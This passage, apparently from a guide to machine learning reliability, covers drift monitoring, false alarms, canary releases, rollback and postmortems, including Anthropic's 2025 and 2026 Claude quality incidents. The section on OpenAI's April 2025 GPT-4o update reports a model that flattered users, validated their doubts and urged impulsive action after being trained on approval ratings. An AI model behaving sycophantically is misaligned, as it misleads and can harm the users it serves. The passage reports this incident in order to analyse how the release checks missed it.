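In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public income dataset with 14 features, drawing each day's batch from the reference data so that no drift existed. With ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on 29 days at 100 records, and on an average of 1.6 days at 200. It raised no false alarms at 300 records or more.

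Very large samples cause a different problem: statistical tests detect changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test rejects the hypothesis that nothing changed, with a p-value of 0.15%. Ba's rule would also flag the change because, although the index is only 0.0001, the scaled value is 5, above the limit of 3.84 for two bins. A sensible alarm would go off only for changes that are both larger than chance would explain and large enough to matter. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the samples, and Ba recommends a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, when some categories are rare.

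Testing many features multiplies the false alarms. At the 5% level, daily tests on 100 unchanged features produce five false alarms a day on average. If the features are independent, the chance of a day with none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature's p-value must be 0.05% or lower, which makes small real changes harder to detect. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 5% × its rank ÷ the number of tests, and flags that feature and all those ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the alarms raised. Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction reduced false alarms, but the published counts are the same with and without it, so the experiment provides no evidence of a benefit.

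Monitoring slices separately adds still more tests, but a team needs them. If one country has 2% of the fraud and the share caught there falls from 90% to 40%, the overall share falls by just one percentage point. The example requirement *Fraud detection drift detected within 1 hour* from arc42 calls for an alert when the index for the model's scores reaches 0.2 in two consecutive 15-minute windows. The alert must name every merchant category, country and payment method whose own index is that high. Waiting for a second window removes many chance alarms. But a slice with only 50 payments could still often reach 0.2 by chance, so each slice needs a minimum sample or a longer window.

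### Predictions and actions

A model's scores give the team one distribution to watch instead of hundreds, and the scores hardly change when a feature that the model barely uses drifts. Weichbrodt recommends monitoring the final response, after any business rules have changed the model's output, because the rules can fail too. In one of Weichbrodt's examples, a field used for filtering went from 80% filled to 20%. Simple measures such as the share of empty responses can reveal this kind of fault within minutes on a busy service.

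The whole distribution of a model's scores matters, since the average can stay the same when one group's scores rise and another's fall. But even monitoring the whole distribution cannot detect pure concept drift, in which P(y|x) changes and P(x) does not. A fixed model gives the same score to the same x, so if P(x) has not changed, neither has the distribution of scores.

Sculley and colleagues also proposed action limits, which cap what a system may do and alert a person when it reaches the cap. A fraud model that normally blocks 1% of payments might have a limit of 5% in any ten minutes. If a fault made it mark every payment as fraud, the limit would stop most of the damage before anyone had diagnosed the cause. The limit has to be loose enough that an ordinary busy day does not trigger it, so it misses gradual decline. It also doesn't catch a model that finds no fraud, unless the team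 adds a lower limit.

### Users and late labels

When a fraud model blocks legitimate payments, customers will try another card, call support or give up, and the company can see this within hours. Missed fraud takes longer to show. User behaviour can also expose problems that nobody thought to measure. For example, users of Anthropic's Claude models have noticed worse answers that the company's internal checks missed. But user behaviour is noisy, and a slow website or a price rise can change it too. Weichbrodt finds that monitoring the model's responses can detect smaller changes, since every request produces a response.

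Labels are the only direct evidence of concept drift, and their delay varies greatly. A food delivery service learns the true delivery time in about an hour, while a bank that predicts defaults over the next 12 months has to wait a year. In card fraud, Dal Pozzolo (2015) described investigators who quickly label a small number of alerts, while most labels come days later, after customers have had time to report unauthorised charges. The early labels cover only the riskiest payments, so a team can use them to identify false alarms but learns little from them about fraud the model missed.

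The third proposal from Sculley and colleagues, a check for prediction bias, uses these labels. In a working system, the distribution of predicted labels should usually match the distribution of observed ones. If the model's scores imply 10,000 fraudulent payments among those it approved, and customers later report 15,000, something has changed. Like good calibration, a match does not show that the model can tell fraudulent payments from honest ones. Errors can also cancel out. If two countries have equal traffic and a true fraud rate of 1% each, a model that predicts 1.5% for one and 0.5% for the other still gets the total right. Comparing predicted and observed rates for each country reveals both errors.

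### Which alerts should interrupt an engineer

SREs generally prefer to alert on symptoms that users feel, because there are too many possible causes to list. Weichbrodt applies this to machine learning by starting from the model's output and working backwards. The first things to monitor are live quality, where labels arrive in time, and whatever outcome the business most fears. One team feared that its loan model would reject people unfairly, so it set an alert for when precision, here the share of rejections that were correct, fell below 95%. The distribution of the model's responses comes next. Input drift comes last, as a way to find the cause of an alert, except for training-serving skew, which Weichbrodt also puts first.

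The talk quotes a data scientist at a lending company whose new monitoring tool reported changed inputs several times a week, mostly because of business changes upstream: "We did not take any action on the alerts." Shankar and Parameswaran found a similar pattern when they trained a model on New York taxi rides from January 2020 to predict large tips. They compared each later week's data with the training data using Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which measure the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The tests reported significant drift from February onwards, but accuracy did not begin to fall until late March, so an engineer who responded to every alert would have spent weeks on drift that did no visible harm.

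Retraining when only the input distribution, P(x), has changed can waste labels as well as time. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested drift detectors on artificial data streams of 20,000 records, each with a change halfway through, and used ten random repetitions of each kind of change. When only P(x) changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. In one of the streams where the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y|x), changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.604 to 0.862. A detector that monitored only inputs missed every change in P(y|x).

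### When symptoms come too late

Symptom-based alerting is weakest when damage builds up before anyone notices it. A bank that waited for defaults could issue bad loans for a year. Oda measured how label delays affect drift detection. Without a delay, Oda's method detected concept drift after 1,300 records. Delaying the labels by 1,000 or 2,000 records postponed detection by the same number of records. The delay did not slow detection of data drift, because that part of the method needs no labels.

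*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested how much a team can detect before labels arrive, using 590,540 real e-commerce transactions over 182 days, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Solozobov trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then monitored 52 features, the model's scores and its uncertainty over the next five 30-day windows without labels. Adding noise to three features produced a signal in every window, whether or not some of the labels also changed. When Solozobov left the features alone and relabelled fraudulent transactions as honest, lowering the fraud rate in the last window to 0.2%, every monitor's readings were identical to those with no change.

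The second result was inevitable because none of the monitors used the labels. The perfect detection rate may not carry over to live systems, because the added noise was strong enough to push the feature index to 13 times the study's upper limit. The experiment supports using input drift as an early warning, but the absence of an alert is not evidence that P(y|x) is stable.

Some methods try to estimate quality before the labels arrive. Suppose the fraud model was right on 98% of shop payments, 95% of website payments and 90% of app payments in a labelled test. If those channels make up 50%, 30% and 20% of payments, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. If the shares shift to 40%, 30% and 30%, the same results give 94.7%, so the team can expect the app's growth to lower accuracy by 0.8 points. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this calculation assumes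 P(y|x) has not changed. Estimates based on the model's own confidence have a similar weakness, because they need well-calibrated scores. Solozobov notes that concept drift damages calibration and typically makes these estimates too optimistic.

Faster substitutes can help when true labels arrive late. *Mind the gap* describes models at Meta that predict nonpayment, for which true labels take weeks or months to arrive. The researchers trained on temporary labels based on signals from shortly after each transaction, and a test on live traffic showed a statistically significant rise in revenue. A fraud team could have investigators review a random sample of recent payments and enlarge the sample when inputs drift. The team would then respond to an input alert by quickly measuring the model's quality, without waking an engineer or starting a retraining job.

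Evidence about which monitors work in live systems is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production. Concept drift was the least monitored property, appearing in just two sources. Comparisons between drift detectors are also hard to trust, because *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) found that existing benchmarks use different models, test procedures and measures of success.

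### How fraud models age

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) measured how fraud detection declined over four successive time windows, using Isolation Forest, an algorithm that scores how unusual each record is. Without retraining, the model's F1 score fell from 0.27 in the first window to 0.20 in the fourth. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, with recall, the share of fraud that the model flags. A summary of precision and recall across all alarm thresholds fell by 46%.

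Retraining helped only a little. In the fourth window, a model retrained on the third had the best F1, at 0.22. That model had also scored highest in the first window, at 0.30, so its advantage was no greater on recent payments than on old ones. Its training data may have contained better examples of fraud. Later fraud also seems to have been harder to detect, since every model's F1 fell. An alert on the model's age would have prompted retraining, but most of the loss would have remained.

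## Releasing, diagnosing and repairing models

New data can repair a model that has gone out of date, but many failures have nothing to do with what a model has learned. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) examined the outages of one of the largest and oldest continuous machine learning pipelines at Google. They classified each outage by whether its cause was specific to machine learning and by whether it arose because the system is distributed, meaning that many machines have to coordinate their work. Overloaded servers would count as a distributed failure but not a machine learning one, while a badly chosen training setting would be the reverse.

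Most of the outages were not centred on machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline being distributed. The abstract gives no counts. According to McGlohon, 30% of the outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% were "inherent to distributed systems", which leaves at least 30% that were neither. Secondary accounts often say that 60 of 96 outages were unrelated to machine learning, but that count isn't in McGlohon's slides either.

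The study covers one pipeline at one company, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. It also relies on postmortems, which engineers write only for failures they have noticed. It therefore probably underrepresents silent degradation, and so the faults most specific to machine learning.

### Releasing in stages

The first common cause McGlohon lists is an improperly validated rollout of new code, configuration or data. Engineers can test new code and configuration in a staging environment, a copy of the system that serves no customers. But retraining can produce a worse model even when neither has changed, so McGlohon also recommends checking the quality of each new version offline on labelled data.

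The next step is a canary release, which sends a small share of live traffic to the new model and compares its results with the old model's. Suppose a new fraud model blocks every payment, and the team needs an hour to notice. The payment service that receives 10 million requests in four weeks gets about 14,900 an hour. If the new model handled all of them, it would exceed the four-week error budget of 10,000 failures within that hour. With a 1% canary, it would block about 149 payments.

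If the canary looks healthy, the team increases its share of payments in steps, perhaps to 5%, 25% and then 100%. Because payments are assigned at random, a holiday or a new scam affects both models equally, so comparing them is fairer than comparing this week with last week. But a small canary provides little evidence about small groups of payments. A country with 2% of the traffic would contribute only about three payments an hour to the 1% canary.

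Late labels are a bigger problem, because a canary may not reveal missed fraud for months. Few teams will delay a release that long. Teams can instead keep a small share of traffic on the old model until the labels arrive, and store that model with its code, settings and feature definitions so they can roll back to it. Engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) relied on such rollbacks, along with on-call rotations and elaborate rules to block incorrect outputs.

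Google researchers had turned much of this procedure into a checklist in 2017. *The ML Test Score*, by Eric Breck, D. Sculley and colleagues, listed 28 tests in four groups of seven: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. The list included canary releases and rollback. A team earned half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score was the lowest of the four group totals, so a team could not make up for poor monitoring with extra data tests. The score measured whether a team ran its tests, so a team with a high score could still release a bad model.

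### A release that passed its tests

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model passed the company's checks. Offline evaluations of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small group the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users.

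The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault. One of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to the training rewards. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test that counts their approval. OpenAI believes that the update weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have contributed to the fault in combination, an example of the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described.

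The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored the model for the next two days, after it had reached all users. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night engineers changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. They began the rollback on Monday and took about 24 hours to complete it, to keep the service stable. OpenAI has since said it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good, add sycophancy tests, and consider letting volunteers try models early.

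### When the previous model is no better

Rollback worked for OpenAI because the fault was in the new model. If the service that supplies customer histories fails, the old fraud model will receive the same blanks as the new one. If the stored training data is damaged, the old model may work for now, but it will go stale because the team cannot safely retrain until they have repaired the data.

A model can give poor results even when nothing in the system is broken. *Nothing to Recommend It* (Underwood, 2021) describes an invented online yarn shop. One warm spring day, customer support reports several days of complaints about "weird" search results, and finance reports that revenue is down. The engineer investigating finds that the model's configuration is stable and its training data recent, with no serving errors and no training-serving skew. The engineer and a colleague then compare 100,000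 search queries from that day with 100,000 from four weeks earlier. Customers now want lighter yarn because of the weather, but the best supplier of it has run out of almost everything. The model can't recommend products that the shop doesn't have, so it recommends odd ones.

The shop needs a new supplier, so neither an earlier model nor retraining would help. The case fits the view in *Incident Response*, a chapter of O'Reilly's *Reliable Machine Learning*, that machine learning incidents differ from others mainly because models are so closely connected to the real world and to users' behaviour. That connection also explains why Gabi had to talk to support, finance and retail managers as well as engineers.

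Gabi and the colleague should have anonymised customers' queries before reading them during the investigation. Underwood recommends that engineers have no access to user data by default, and that privacy experts review any emergency access afterwards.

### Deciding who should investigate

On Google Prodcast, Underwood gave a rule of thumb for finding the cause when a model performs badly. If a brand-new model is terrible, its developer should take it back. If a model has worked unchanged for two to four weeks and then goes bad at the same time as five others, the infrastructure is probably at fault.

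The second half of the rule is based on probability. If six models each had a 1% chance of failing in a given week for unrelated reasons, all six would fail in the same week about once in a trillion weeks. A common cause is far more likely, but it isn't necessarily the infrastructure. A new scam could hurt six fraud models at once, and so could a supplier changing an input they share. The rule also doesn't cover a stable model that fails alone, which might have lost one of its own data sources or suffered concept drift.

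The rule addresses whether developers or SREs should handle quality problems, a question Underwood called unsolved in 2021. By 2025 he was still meeting SREs who regarded model quality as "not my problem". He replied that if the model stops doing its job, there is no service left to keep reliable. His rule works best for choosing who investigates first, since the cause may turn out to be in the other team's area.

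### Three bugs in Claude, 2025

In August 2025, when Underwood was Anthropic's head of reliability, several of the company's Claude models began giving worse answers at about the same time. His rule would have correctly pointed to infrastructure, but there were three separate faults, which Anthropic explained in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair |
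|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | New routing logic from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Rollback on 2 September |
| Wrong choice of words | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Rollbacks from 4 September |

The routing fault sent short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version of the model that could read a million tokens at a time. At first it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Once a conversation had gone to a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too, so some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's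 coding tool, had at least one message sent to a wrong server.

The corruption came from a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers and obvious syntax errors appeared in code.

The third fault was the hardest to find. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every candidate and picks at random from the likeliest ones. Some steps used 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, the software that translates programs into chip instructions, had converted others to 32-bit. The steps could therefore produce different likeliest tokens, and the likeliest token was sometimes dropped. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. On 26 August they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed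 the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. A fast approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly less efficient one.

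Anthropic's normal precautions had not caught any of this. The company ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and sent changes to small canary groups first. It concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final answer misses them.

The routing fault was hard to see at first partly because it affected so few requests. If 4% of answers are normally bad and the wrong server raises that to 24% for the requests it handles, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests raises the overall rate only to 4.16%. Someone would have to grade about 135,000 answers for that rise to reach three standard errors. With 16% of requests affected, the overall rate is 7.2%, and about 340 answers are enough. Even a large test would have missed the fault if its requests did not pass through the live routing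 system.

Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. Some complained in early August, but the company could not distinguish their reports from the usual negative feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Privacy controls of the kind Underwood had recommended in 2021 prevented engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The company also lacked a good way to match complaints with recent changes, so when complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

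The delay drew criticism. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reported that the company admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the detailed report on the day it appeared, but wrote that Anthropic had had "a very bad month" for reliability. On 9 September, Anthropic had written in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the routing bug affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, it published the 16% figure for the worst hour.

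InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that Underwood apologised publicly for "a rough summer", which had also included capacity problems in July and August. It also quotes Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter, who was struck by an apparent lack of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code. The published test for the compiler bug only printed its output for someone to read, and Hearn objected that Anthropic's main response was to add more evaluations. That response included evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and continuous quality tests on the live service. Anthropic also added an automatic check for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user complaints without weakening privacy. Hearn's criticism applies best to the compiler bug, which a test comparing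 the approximate method with the exact one might have caught. A unit test of that code could not have revealed the routing fault.

### Three changes to Claude Code, 2026

Seven months later, users of Claude Code were again reporting worse answers, and again there were three overlapping causes. Anthropic explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (23 April 2026) that the faults were in the product built around the models, and that the models and the servers that ran them were fine.

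On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long periods of thinking could make the program look frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays, but it misjudged how much the lower intelligence would matter to users, who complained that the tool seemed less capable. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

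The second change introduced a bug. Claude normally keeps its earlier reasoning during a task, which gives it a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour, to make it quicker and cheaper to resume. The program should have done this once per idle period, but it cleared the reasoning again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored text, which probably explains separate complaints that people were reaching their usage limits too soon.

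Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did unit tests, end-to-end tests and employees' own use of the tool. It appeared only in sessions that had gone idle. An unrelated experiment running only inside the company made it harder to reproduce, and a change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, which engineers already knew about, so it provides little evidence of how many others the reviewer would find or how many false alarms it would raise.

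In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude's instructions telling it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in final answers unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the instructions one at a time to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on 20 April.

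Because the three changes affected different users at different times, the complaints again looked like random variation. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of the tool reproduced the problems. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled subscriptions and felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints. A commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) suspected that Anthropic was really clearing idle sessions to save itself money. In its report, the company mentions cost as well as delay, but describes the cost as the user's.

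Stella Laurenzo, an outside user, measured the decline without ground-truth labels. She analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report does not confirm everything in her audit, though the symptoms closely match the three causes. A team could track this pattern as a proxy metric, since it can count tool calls as soon as they happen.

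Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the instructions. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for changes that "could trade off against intelligence". These last two safeguards depend on someone recognising the risk in advance. The change of 26 March was supposed to remove only reasoning that a session no longer needed, so its developers might well have judged it exempt.
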